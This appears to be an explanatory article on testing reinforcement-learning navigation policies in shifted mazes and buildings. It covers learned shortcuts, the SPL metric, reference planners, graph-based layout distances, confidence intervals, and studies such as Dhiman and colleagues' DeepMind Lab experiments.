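# Testing navigation policies in shifted environments: topology, obstacles, sensor noise and learned shortcuts

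## Navigation policies, learned shortcuts and distribution shift

A navigation policy is a learned function that maps an agent's observations, and sometimes its memory of earlier ones, to movements meant to bring the agent to a goal. The agent may be a marker in a grid maze, a simulated camera in a scanned apartment or a wheeled robot in a laboratory. Conventional robot software uses a path-finding program to search a stored map and a controller to follow the path. A learned policy can go straight from sensor readings to commands without a map.

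Researchers train a policy in a limited set of environments and hope it will work in others. It often works less well there, because the training environments share regularities that the others lack. If the goal is in the same corner of every training maze, for example, a policy can score perfectly by heading for that corner. To test whether a policy depends on such a regularity, experimenters break it. They change which corridors connect, add dead ends, move obstacles, start the agent in an unusual place or add noise to its sensors, and compare the new score with the old one.

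### What a policy receives and returns

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find an invisible target in the top-right corner of a square arena 300 units on a side. Twelve sight lines fan out from the agent, and each returns the distance to the wall it meets and that wall's colour, white or pink. Each distance is one number and each colour is two, so the agent receives 36 numbers per step. It receives neither its own coordinates nor the direction of the target. A small neural network turns the 36 numbers into probabilities for four actions: turn left or right by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), move forward 10 units, or stay put.

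Policies for robots usually receive more input. *Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for a small wheeled robot. Its inputs are 1,200 distances measured by a LiDAR, a laser range sensor, along with the direction and distance to the goal, the robot's velocity and the previous command. Ten times a second, it outputs forward, sideways and turning velocities. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) instead trains an agent with a simulated 256-by-256 depth camera and a position sensor, which the agent uses to compute where the target is. The agent can step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop.

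The direction to the goal is a straight line through any walls in between. An agent can follow this line in an open room, but in a maze it often has to move away from the goal first.

Policies also differ in memory. A reactive policy acts on the current observation or the last few, while a recurrent policy has an internal state that carries information from earlier steps. When a reactive policy returns to a junction from a dead end, it may receive nearly the same readings as on its first visit, and then it has no basis for choosing differently.

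### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error over many episodes, each of which ends when the agent reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of steps. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high total reward more probable. The total usually gives later rewards less weight, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, the value in both robot examples above, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The most common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026) describes PPO as the de facto standard among methods that learn from the policy's own fresh experience.

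Liu and Borisyuk gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, with a limit of 200 steps. Their agents started with random network weights, so they wandered until they happened on the goal, then improved quickly. Most robot training also gives intermediate rewards. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a fixed reward for success, a fixed penalty for a collision, and otherwise c·(dₜ − dₜ₊₁), where d is the distance to the goal and c is a constant, so the agent gets a small reward for each step closer. Wijmans and colleagues measured distance along the shortest walkable path, which means the agent is also rewarded for making a necessary detour. They trained for 2.5 billion steps, which would take about 80 years at one step a second.

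All these rewards depend on where the agent goes and how it moves, so training strengthens any rule that gets the agent to the goal in the training environments, including rules that would be useless elsewhere.

### Training and test distributions

A program that generates mazes from a random seed defines a distribution in which some mazes are likely, some rare and some impossible. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls whatever fixes one environment, such as the seed, a "context", and describes a test by two sets of contexts, one for training and one for evaluation. The policy gets no further training in the test environments. Distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions of environments.

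This leaves room for tests of very different severity.

- New episodes in known environments. The agent returns to a maze from its training, perhaps with a new starting position. Kirk and colleagues note that much research in reinforcement learning evaluated policies on exactly the environment that had served for training.
- New environments from the same generator. The program and its settings stay the same and only the seeds are new. Even this can be hard. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents that had trained on 20,000 random mazes still did noticeably worse on fresh ones.
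- Environments from a shifted distribution. Here the settings change, or the generator does. An agent might train in perfect mazes, which have exactly one path between any two cells, and face mazes with loops in the test.

A common summary measure is the generalisation gap, the average return in the training environments minus the average return in the test environments. The gap is misleading on its own because a policy that moves at random has a gap of about zero, and an easy test set can hide a real weakness. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a supplement to the test score.

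### Learned shortcuts and shorter routes

A learned shortcut is a decision rule that works in the training environments because of a regularity found only there. For example, an agent that trains in a single maze and always starts at the same entrance can learn a fixed sequence of moves, such as forward six cells, left, forward two, right, forward four. This sequence succeeds in every training episode without using sensor input. If the experimenter closes the corridor on the left and opens another, the agent still turns left and hits a wall.

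The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons on images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. The paper also recounts an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle colour differences, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

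Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" only for rules that work on fresh data from the training distribution but fail on shifted data. They call a rule that already fails on the fresh data overfitting. Whether a stored route is a shortcut therefore depends on the training distribution. If the agent trained on one maze, the route passes every test drawn from that distribution and is a shortcut. A route stored for one of a thousand training mazes fails on the next seed, so it is overfitting. Experiments on navigation rarely need this distinction, since in both cases the agent has learned something about particular places and cannot use it elsewhere.

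Animal psychologists use "shortcut" literally, to mean a shorter route through space, and taking one used to count as evidence of rich spatial knowledge. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to reach food by a path with several right-angled bends, then blocked the path and offered a fan of 18 new ones. About 36% of the rats chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. Tolman took this as a sign of a cognitive map, an internal representation of places and their relations that does not depend on where the animal currently stands. But Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments with this kind of maze, including the original, and found that animals or people took the shorter route more often than chance in only 17% of them. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices*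 reports that people in a virtual copy of the maze mostly followed the route they had learned or walked towards the light. Duvelle and Grieves reject this maze as a demonstration of cognitive maps, but not cognitive maps themselves, which have other support. Some work on artificial agents also uses "shortcut" in the spatial sense. In Liu and Borisyuk's work, it is a gap in a wall that was open in some training episodes, so their agents could practise the shorter route and did not have to infer it.

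### Outcome rates and SPL

The simplest scores for a robot that can crash are the shares of episodes that end in each possible way. The success rate is the share that end at the goal, the collision rate is the share that end in a crash, and the timeout rate is the share that reach the step limit. Jestel and colleagues set the limit at 512 steps, or 51.2 seconds of simulated time. If episodes can end only in these three ways, the rates add up to 100%. An agent with a stop action can also fail by stopping in the wrong place.

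Studies differ in what counts as reaching the goal, and success rates measured with different distance tolerances are not comparable. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's report meant to make navigation studies easier to compare, recommends requiring the agent to signal that it has finished, so that it gets no credit for passing the goal by chance. It suggests a tolerance of twice the agent's body width. Wijmans and colleagues allowed 20 centimetres. For robots that follow spoken or written directions, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as typical. It also defines an "oracle" success rate, which credits an agent for coming within range at any moment. An oracle rate much higher than the ordinary rate suggests that the agent has trouble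 judging when to stop.

The success rate is also blind to wandering. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommended success weighted by path length (SPL) as the main measure:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of episodes. For episode i, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's path. The maximum in the denominator keeps an episode from scoring above 1 when the agent stops just within the goal tolerance and so travels slightly less than lᵢ. Three invented episodes show the arithmetic.

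| Episode | S | l (metres) | p (metres) | S · l / max(p, l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal with a small detour | 1 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| Reaches the goal after exploring a dead end | 1 | 6 | 15 | 0.4 |
| Crashes on the way | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The SPL is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.4, while the success rate is 67%. An agent that took the perfect path in 40% of episodes and crashed in the rest would also have an SPL of 0.4, so it is useful to report both figures.

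In 2018 the working group expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex unseen environments. Wijmans and colleagues passed that within about a year, scoring 0.948 on the test buildings of a public competition. SPL has remained in use, and *OdorSpaces* (2026), on agents that track smells through buildings, still has it as the primary measure. Its known weakness is that the shortest path is the one taken by someone who already knows the layout and the position of the goal. To address this, *StopWatch* (2026), on agents that search for objects, adds a version in which l is the distance covered by a competent exploring program in the same episode. The same problem arises in an unseen maze even when the agent knows where the goal is, because it can't tell from a junction which branch is a dead end. A sensible explorer will score below 1 there, while an agent that has memorised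 the maze can score exactly 1. Some of the fall in SPL between a familiar maze and a new one is therefore the normal result of not knowing the way.

### Exposure to the test environment

Because knowing the layout helps an agent so much, Anderson and colleagues asked researchers to measure and report how much experience an agent has of a test environment before the test begins. At the time, this ranged from none to a few minutes to days or weeks of training in the test scene itself. They accepted long exposure if it was reported, since it may suit a robot that will always work in one building. They sorted the options into no prior exploration, a recorded tour supplied with the environment, and a fixed budget for the agent's own exploration. With a budget, researchers can plot performance after 500, 1,000 or 2,000 metres of exploration and show how much of the score comes from familiarity.

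A high score is hard to interpret without that information. Two agents could navigate a maze of 100 cells with a fixed goal in different ways. One has a table that stores the correct move for every cell. The other examines the walls, remembers which branches it has tried and works out where to go. After enough practice, it also takes the shortest path every time. Because the two agents make identical moves, any score computed from those moves is the same for both. Random starting positions would expose an agent that had stored only one route, but not the agent with the table, which covers every starting position.

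New mazes from the same generator make the table useless, but they keep any regularities that the generator builds into all its mazes. An agent trained by Wijmans and colleagues moved through unseen buildings, without a map, along paths within 3 to 5% of the shortest possible, which leaves almost no room for a wrong turn. They suspected that it was exploiting similar regularities in the layout of real homes and offices. As a check, which they called imperfect, they trained a blind agent that had only the position sensor. It coped with short trips, where turning towards the target and walking straight is usually enough, but on trips of 20 to 25 metres its SPL was 0.3, against 0.95 for the agent with a depth camera. The camera therefore matters a great deal over long distances, but the comparison cannot show whether the sighted agent would find its way through any building or only recognises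 the usual arrangement of doors and hallways. Tests in buildings with unusual floor plans could separate those two explanations.

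## How a shifted environment is built and how a drop is read

A test environment has four parts that an experimenter can adjust: a connectivity graph, an obstacle field, a start and a goal, and a model of the agent's sensors. To find out whether a policy depends on one of them, the experimenter changes that part, leaves the others as they were in training, and checks that the goal is still reachable. If the policy's score falls, a learned shortcut is one of several possible causes.

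### The four parts

The connectivity graph records which places have a free passage between them, regardless of distances and shapes. In a grid maze, each cell is a node and each open passage is an edge. A square maze of 100 cells has 180 pairs of neighbouring cells. A perfect maze of this size has open passages between exactly 99 of those pairs, just enough to connect every cell, and walls between the other 81. Removing any of these walls creates a loop. The maze generator of Jestel and colleagues grows a perfect maze from one cell by attaching neighbouring cells at random, then removes a chosen fraction of the walls, which also reduces the number of dead ends. To test connectivity alone, the experimenter keeps the corridor width, start and goal the same. Trip length is harder to hold fixed, because a new passage can shorten it, so the experimenter measures the shortest path before and after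 the change.

The obstacle field is the positions, shapes and sizes of the obstacles. It determines the clearance, which is the free distance between obstacles or between the agent and the nearest one. Jestel and colleagues scatter circles and polygons over an open floor with a guaranteed minimum gap, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.25 metres depending on the map. Their robot measures 32 by 24 centimetres, or 40 along the diagonal, so it fits through the narrowest gap at any angle.

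Reducing clearance can also change connectivity. If a gap becomes narrower than the robot, the robot can no longer use that passage, although a smaller robot could. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation program that applies this principle by assigning two points in a laser scan to the same obstacle when they are less than a robot's diameter apart. A test of clearance alone therefore has to leave every necessary gap wide enough for the robot.

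Start and goal positions also follow rules in training. Jestel and colleagues keep 25 centimetres free around each possible start. The robot's corners are 20 centimetres from its centre, so it always begins with at least 5 centimetres to spare. A start closer to a wall than this is outside the training distribution, even on a familiar map. Moving the start usually changes the distance to the goal, so a fair comparison uses new starts with trips of similar length.

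The sensor model covers what the agent measures, how far and how wide it can sense, and how large the errors are. McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation*, varied the errors one kind at a time on a simulated wheeled robot while keeping its navigation rules the same. In one series, they added noise to the measured velocity, which accumulates into an error in the estimated position. In others, the robot failed to recognise places it had visited or misjudged its distance from the target.

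### Checking that a solution exists

A reference planner is a classical path-finding program that runs on the same map as the policy to check whether a route exists. The usual choice is A*. It keeps a list of the cells it has reached and repeatedly extends the one with the smallest sum of distance travelled and straight-line distance to the goal. If A* runs out of cells before it reaches the goal, there is no route on that grid. If it succeeds, it gives the shortest path length used to compute SPL. To allow for the robot's body, the experimenter thickens the walls on the planner's map and treats the robot as a point.

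Some generators, such as those for perfect mazes, guarantee a solution by construction, while others check for one. The generator of McGuire and colleagues uses two random walkers, starting from the start and the target, to carve corridors until 40% of the grid is filled. If the corridors do not connect the start with the target, the generator begins again. Otherwise it divides the remaining space into rooms and adds doors. A* then finds a path on the finished map, and the robot's path length is compared with the length of that path.

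The planner's grid can be too coarse to show a narrow gap. Jestel and colleagues raised the minimum gap on two of their four kinds of map, from 0.5 to 0.7 metres on one and to 0.55 on the other, so that A* would have enough free cells. If the planner succeeds, a route exists, but the planner works from a complete map. An agent with only local sensors might not find the route within the step limit.

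### Measuring the distance between layouts

Two mazes can differ by one passage or by nearly all of them, so it is useful to measure the difference. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) does this for road maps. The paper studies trajectory prediction, in which a model forecasts where a vehicle will go, so no agent navigates in its tests. But the method needs only graphs, so it could also be used on mazes, which are already graphs.

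They took about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, converted each map to a graph and computed a descriptor called NetLSD. The descriptor simulates a flow of heat. A unit of heat on one node spreads along the edges, and after a time t some of it is still on that node. Adding up what remains for every possible starting node gives the heat trace:

h(t) = Σⱼ exp(−t·λⱼ)

The λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that encodes its edges. h(t) reflects each node's immediate surroundings at short times and the graph's overall layout at long times. The descriptor consists of the values of h(t) at many times, and two graphs are close if these values are close.

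Adding one passage between the ends of a row of four cells turns the row into a ring. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 for the row and 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the ring. The heat trace is 1.965 for the row and 1.871 for the ring at t = 1, and 1.237 and 1.102 at t = 3. Heat leaves its starting cell faster in the ring because the ring has no dead ends.

Navarro and colleagues then sorted the maps into 10 groups by agglomerative clustering, which starts with each map in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. To choose the test maps, they computed a silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a map's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the group is compact and far from the others. They used the groups with the highest scores as the test set and trained the models on the rest.

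The test maps were mostly long, parallel roads with few crossings, simpler than the dense junctions in the training set. Four learned models' errors in final position still rose by 7.6% to 36.6%, compared with changes of about 1% or less under a random split. A baseline model that received only the vehicle's own past movement, and no map, improved by 4.6%, so the test scenes were not harder in every respect. This suggests that the change in road layout caused the larger errors. But each model was trained only once per split, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

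Navarro and colleagues also report two scores for each model. Quality measures the model's errors against the baseline's, and stability measures them against the same model's errors under a random split. Like the generalisation gap, stability can make a poor model look good. In their results, ranking the models by stability nearly reversed their ranking by quality.

This descriptor gives a maze and its mirror image a distance of zero because they have the same graph, yet a route stored for one is useless in the other. The descriptor also leaves out the start and the goal. Closing one passage beside the goal hardly changes the heat trace of a large maze, but it can turn a short trip into a long one. The distance between two layouts can show how unusual a test maze is, but to predict whether a policy will fail there, the experimenter also needs a hypothesis about the rule the policy follows.

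### Four rules under five shifts

Suppose a perfect maze has its start in the bottom-left corner and its goal in the top-right. The correct route only goes up or right, and every side branch begins with a move down or left. A policy trained only in this maze could reach the goal every time by following any of four rules.

- Replay a stored route. The agent makes a fixed sequence of moves and ignores its sensors.
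- Head straight for the goal. The agent makes the free move that brings it closest to the goal, and stays put if every free move would take it further away.
- Follow the right-hand wall. The agent keeps a wall on its right until it meets the goal.
- Plan on a map. The agent has an accurate map of the current maze, searches it for the shortest path from its estimated position and follows that path.

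The first, second and fourth rules even produce identical moves here. The table shows what happens when the environment changes.

| Rule | New start | U-shaped pocket | Added loops | Start beside a detached wall | Noisier position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay a stored route | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Head straight for the goal | Depends on the start | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Gets worse |
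| Follow the right-hand wall | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Circles for ever | Succeeds |
| Plan on a map | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Gets worse |

In the new-start test, the maze stays the same but the agent begins in another cell. The stored moves now take it into a wall or to the wrong place. Heading straight for the goal works only if the path from the new cell gets closer to it at every step. The wall-follower and the planner do not depend on any particular start.

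The experimenter makes the pocket by closing a passage on the old route and opening one in a side branch, which keeps the maze perfect. The old corridor is now a dead end pointing towards the goal. The stored route leads into it. The direct approach also enters it and gets stuck, because every way out initially leads away from the goal. Gu and colleagues call such a place a local minimum and note that the usual reward for progress conflicts with the detour the agent needs to make. The wall-follower follows the pocket's walls back out, and the planner never enters it.

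Extra openings away from the old route create the added loops, so the stored moves are all still possible, and the agent that heads straight for the goal meets the same choices as before. The wall-follower succeeds because the start and the goal both touch the outer wall. All four rules reach the goal, so success here does not distinguish them. Loops matter for some other rules, such as dead-end filling, which solves a maze on paper by erasing its dead ends.

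In the fourth shift, the experimenter clears the floor around a block of wall and starts the agent against the block, with the block on its right and open floor between the agent and the goal. The stored route fails because it begins from the wrong place. The direct approach and planning both work, but the wall-follower keeps circling the block.

Sensor noise affects only the rules that use the noisy sensor. When the position estimate is wrong, the direct approach takes a wrong bearing and the planner turns at the wrong junction. The wall-follower uses only its short-range wall sensor, so noise in that sensor would harm it but position noise would not. The stored route uses no sensors, so it still works if the agent's movements are exact.

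A shift is informative only where the candidate rules would produce different outcomes. The pocket and the detached wall together distinguish all four rules. A stored route fails both tests, and a planner passes both. Heading straight fails only in the pocket, and wall-following fails only at the detached wall.

### Why wall-following works in perfect mazes

In a perfect maze, all the walls are connected, because a detached section would have a loop of corridor around it and a perfect maze has no loops. An agent that keeps its right hand on the wall therefore follows a single closed outline that passes through every cell. At each junction it takes the rightmost exit, explores that branch to the end, returns and takes the next one, so it uses every passage twice, once in each direction. A maze of n cells has n − 1 passages, so the full tour takes 2(n − 1) moves, or 198 for 100 cells, and the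 agent reaches the goal somewhere along the way. In a 10-by-10 maze like the one above, the shortest route between opposite corners takes 18 moves. With a limit of 100 steps, the planner would always succeed, but a correctly working wall-follower could still time out.

A detached wall has a closed outline, so an agent that follows it returns to where it started. If the goal does not touch that outline, the agent circles the wall forever, because its rule has no memory and produces the same moves each time. *Evolving Indoor Navigational Strategies Using Gated Recurrent Units In NEAT* (2019) notes that real indoor spaces often have loops and detached sections, and that plain wall-following is unsuitable for them.

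McGuire and colleagues tried these simple rules in 200 generated floor plans, each 14 metres square, with 300 seconds per attempt. The goal was usually in open space, and the pure wall-follower almost never came within a metre of it. A combined rule, Com, heads for the goal, follows a wall when one blocks the way and leaves the wall as soon as the direction to the goal is clear. It succeeded about 60% of the time. When it failed, it was often stuck in an endless loop, because it has no memory of where it has been. Four related rules that store some information, such as the closest distance to the goal so far, succeeded about 90% of the time.

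Learned policies can acquire similar rules, and the training environments influence which ones. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained recurrent agents that sensed only their own position and heading. An agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates learned the shortest paths and reached every goal there, but reached none in a new building. Agents trained in 483 buildings, with coordinates reset each episode, spent most of their time near walls and reached 95.1% of goals in unseen buildings, with an SPL of 62.9%. Both experiments used the same network and training procedure.

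### Other explanations of a drop

Success may drop only because the task has become harder. A reference planner shows whether a route still exists and how much longer it is. A second control is a policy of the same design trained in the shifted environments from the start. For example, in Jestel and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained only among scattered obstacles reached 3.3% of goals in mazes, while one trained in mazes reached 75.1%. The first policy's training therefore accounts for about 72 points of its shortfall. The remaining 25 points come from the difficulty of the mazes or from limitations that both policies share.

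The policy may also lack memory. If a reactive policy gets stuck in a pocket, the experimenter can train a recurrent variant with the same sensors on the same maps. When Wijmans and colleagues erased everything except the current observation from their blind agents' memory, success fell to nearly zero. Performance improved as they restored more of the past, up to about 1,000 steps. But erasing memory from an agent trained with it could lower the score simply because the condition is unfamiliar, so they also trained agents with limited memory from the start. These did better than the agents with erased memories, but even those with the longest limit, 256 steps, did not match agents with unlimited memory. A recurrent variant is a weak control if its training maps contain no dead ends, because training then doesn't reward remembering them.

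A perception fault can produce the same score as missing memory. Com1, one of the rules in McGuire and colleagues' study, stores the robot's closest distance to the goal so far and lets the robot leave a wall only when it gets closer than that. With exact distances, Com1 succeeded in about 90% of floor plans. When the distance error had a standard deviation of 6 metres, its success fell to about 60%, the level of Com, which has no memory. Com1 still had its memory, but the stored distances were wrong. An experimenter can detect such a fault by supplying clean input, such as the exact distance from the simulator, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the score recovers.

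Privileged input, which the robot would not normally have, can also help show whether a policy fails at steering or at route-finding. Jestel and colleagues gave some of their policies five direction vectors that trace the next 2.5 metres of the A* path. A policy that succeeds only with these vectors can avoid obstacles well enough but cannot find the route.

The remaining cause is chance.

### Intervals, paired episodes and training seeds

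A success rate from a limited number of episodes is an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. For a measured rate p over n independent episodes, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. At p = 0.5, it reduces to 0.5 ± z/(2√(n + z²)). For 100 episodes, the margin is 1.96/(2√103.84) = 0.096, so the interval runs from 40.4% to 59.6%. For 500 episodes, the margin is 1.96/(2√503.84) = 0.044 and the interval runs from 45.6% to 54.4%. Five times as many episodes make the interval a little less than half as wide.

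The simpler textbook formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an agent fails in all 100 episodes, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true success rate were certainly 0, while the Wilson interval extends up to 3.7%. An NVIDIA article on its robot-testing platform RoboLab uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is somewhat more cautious. For a 90% success rate in 70 attempts, Clopper-Pearson gives 80.5% to 95.9% and Wilson gives 80.8% to 95.1%.

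Comparing a policy's results on paired mazes reduces the effect of chance. The experimenter makes each shifted maze from an original one, for example by closing a single passage, and runs the policy on both with the same start and goal. Suppose the policy succeeds in 50 of 100 original mazes and 40 of the shifted ones, with 15 pairs changing from success to failure and 5 from failure to success. If the two sets of 100 mazes were unrelated, the 95% margin on this 10-point drop would be about ±14 points, so the drop could be due to chance. With pairing, only the 20 pairs that changed contribute to the uncertainty, and the margin is about ±8.5 points.

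None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. Two networks with the same design and training maps can learn different rules because their initial weights or the order of their experiences differed. Jestel and colleagues trained every policy three times and tested each copy on the same 4,000 maps, 1,000 of each of four kinds. The average success rate varied between copies with a standard deviation of 1.1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the training maps. The Wilson margin for 4,000 episodes is at most ±1.5 points. Testing one copy on more maps would have made its score more precise but would not have measured the variation between copies.

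### Choosing which shifts to test

The experimenter chose both shifts, the pocket and the detached wall, by hand, each to test a prediction made in advance. With this method, the experimenter can give every policy the same test and make the maps differ in only one respect, but can miss failures that nobody thought of.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, instead derive the shift from a policy's failures. They tested agents that search simulated homes for a named object. After running an agent on a set of test episodes, they gave a language model 15 successes and 15 failures, each with measurements such as the number of rooms and the length of the shortest path. The model proposed features that might explain the failures and wrote code to compute them. A program then calculated each feature for every episode and compared success rates between the episodes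 with the lowest third of values and those with the highest third. It kept a feature only if the gap was statistically significant and at least 10 percentage points, and the feature added information to those already found. Episodes set aside for checking also had to show a gap of at least 5 points in the same direction.

The agents had different weak points. A policy trained with DD-PPO had its largest gap, 28.5 points, on target visibility, the share of standing positions in the target's room from which the target is visible. Uni-NaVid, a model that navigates from video and language, had its largest gap, 37.3 points, on the fraction of the shortest path that the agent must walk before the target comes into view. The general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash had a gap of 37.6 points on the same measure as Uni-NaVid.

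These gaps come from comparing different episodes within one test set, so they are correlations. Homes where the target stays hidden for most of the route may also have more rooms or longer routes, and an object visible from only a few places is harder for any agent to find. Selecting the largest of several gaps also tends to overstate its size. The language model could build features only from a list of measurements that the researchers had drawn up.

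Zhang and colleagues then changed the suspected factor directly by moving targets, choosing new starts and generating new homes. One round of further training on the results raised the DD-PPO policy's overall success from 82.1% to 85.4%, compared with 82.3% after the same amount of training in random homes. With 1,550 test episodes, chance in the choice of episodes would not readily explain that gain. Gemini received worked examples in its prompt instead of further training, and rose from 41.0% to 44.3% over two rounds. Its gain is uncertain because it had only 300 test episodes, where the Wilson margin for a single rate is about ±5.5 points. To confirm that visibility itself causes failures, an experimenter could run a paired test, moving the target within the same room and running the unchanged policy on both versions.

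When an agent's observations are simple enough, a third option is to test all of them. *AMaze* (Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova, 2024) generates mazes with signs at the junctions, some of them misleading. In the simplest version, the agent receives eight numbers that describe the walls and signs in its current cell and the direction it came from. *AMaze* lists every possible combination, gives each to the policy and checks whether the policy chooses the correct move.

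This reveals abilities that tests on whole mazes can hide. In a maze, one early mistake can ruin an episode even if the policy would have handled every later junction correctly. Godin-Dubois and colleagues compared several training methods. When trained on a single difficult maze with the A2C algorithm, the median agent chose correctly for 74.3% of inputs and solved 34% of 18 test mazes. With PPO and a person choosing new mazes during training, the figures were 74.7% and 67%. The second group solved about twice as many mazes with almost the same input score, so its remaining mistakes must have mattered less in those mazes. Testing every possible input gives each one equal weight, including inputs that are rare in mazes or never appeared in training. It is also feasible only for very small observations. If each of the 1,200 LiDAR distances in Jestel and colleagues' robot could take just two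 values, there would be more than 10³⁶¹ combinations to test.

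## From one familiar maze to unseen mazes

An agent trained in a single maze can store the layout in its network's weights, but in an unseen maze it has to learn the layout during the episode and keep it in memory. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning could do this.

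### A camera agent in five stages

The mazes were in DeepMind Lab, a 3D game engine. The agent received a first-person camera image, its previous action and its previous reward, and could move forwards or backwards or turn left or right. A convolutional network, a type suited to images, condensed each image and passed the result to a recurrent network. The design simplified one that Mirowski and colleagues published in 2017.

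Each episode lasted 1,200 steps. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, each apple scattered around the maze earned 1, and a small penalty discouraged the agent from moving along the walls. When the agent reached the goal, it went back to a starting position in the same maze, and the goal stayed where it was. To score well, the agent had to find the goal once and then return to it as often as possible.

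The five stages vary the goal, the start and the map. A random goal changes position between episodes, and a random start changes after every visit to the goal.

| Stage | Goal | Start | Map | What a perfect agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Repeats one route |
| 2 | Fixed | Random | Fixed | Knows the route from every position |
| 3 | Random | Fixed | Fixed | Finds the goal, then remembers where it is |
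| 4 | Random | Random | Fixed | Also works out its own position after each restart |
| 5 | Random | Random | Random | Also learns the layout during the episode |

For stages 1 to 4, Dhiman and colleagues trained and tested each agent on the same map, and repeated this for ten maps. For stage 5, they trained agents on up to 1,000 maps and tested them on 100 unseen ones. They also took the agent trained on 1,000 maps and tested it on the original ten, which were in its training set.

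### Time to find the goal and time to find it again

The total reward does not show whether an agent remembers anything, because an agent that explores quickly also scores well. Dhiman and colleagues therefore used a ratio from Mirowski and colleagues' work, which divides the time to find the goal for the first time by the average time to find it again:

ratio = τ₁ / [(τ_N − τ₁) / (N − 1)]

Here τ₁ is the step at which the agent first reaches the goal, τ_N is the step at which it last reaches it, and N is the number of visits. The agent has to explore to find the goal the first time, but on later trips it can use what it remembers. A ratio well above 1 means that finding the goal once made it easier to find again.

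Suppose agent A first reaches the goal at step 300 and then every 100 steps until step 1,200. It makes 10 visits, and the ratio of its time to the first visit to its time between later visits is 300/100 = 3. Agent B reaches the goal every 100 steps from the start, so it makes 12 visits and earns more reward, but its ratio is 100/100 = 1. B is the better explorer, but only A gets faster after finding the goal. B would also score better on time to the first visit, which was the usual measure for unseen mazes.

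The ratio is meaningful only if the goal's position is unknown at the start of the episode. In stages 1 and 2 even a perfect agent should score about 1, because it has learned the position in training. Averaging over episodes also tends to inflate the ratio. If luck alone produces a ratio of 3 in one episode and 1/3 in another, the average is 1.67, so an average slightly above 1 is weak evidence of memory.

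A second measure divides the distance the agent travels on its return trips by the approximate shortest distance. A value of 1 means it returns by the shortest path.

### Results on familiar and unseen maps

When the goal and the map were fixed, the agent took nearly the shortest path, even from random starts. When only the map was fixed, the time ratio was generally above 1, so the agent made some use of what it had found, but its return trips were longer than necessary. On the 100 unseen maps, Dhiman and colleagues found no measurable sign that the agent used a map. Reward rose when they increased the number of training maps from 10 to 100, but did not rise significantly further at 500 or 1,000. They suggest that 100 maps were enough for the agent to learn a general way of exploring and that further maps added nothing.

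Dhiman and colleagues describe this as a failure to transfer map use to unseen maps. But the agent with 1,000 training maps also had a ratio close to 1 on the ten maps it had seen in training, so it had no ability to use maps that it could transfer. The agents that did use a map had only one maze to learn, so their weights could hold the layout and their memory needed to hold only the goal's position. This makes a missing ability a better explanation than a learned shortcut. A perception fault looks less likely, since changing the wall textures or removing the apples made no significant difference, although these tests cover only two aspects of what the agent saw.

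Dhiman and colleagues also tested the agent trained on 1,000 maps in two very simple mazes, each with two routes to the goal. In a square loop, the agent took the shorter route 50.4% (±12.8) of the time, because it set off in whichever direction it was facing. The other maze had a junction where the starting direction did not determine the choice, and the agent took the shorter route 42.6% (±35.1) of the time. It showed no preference for the shorter route in either maze, though the second result has a very wide spread.

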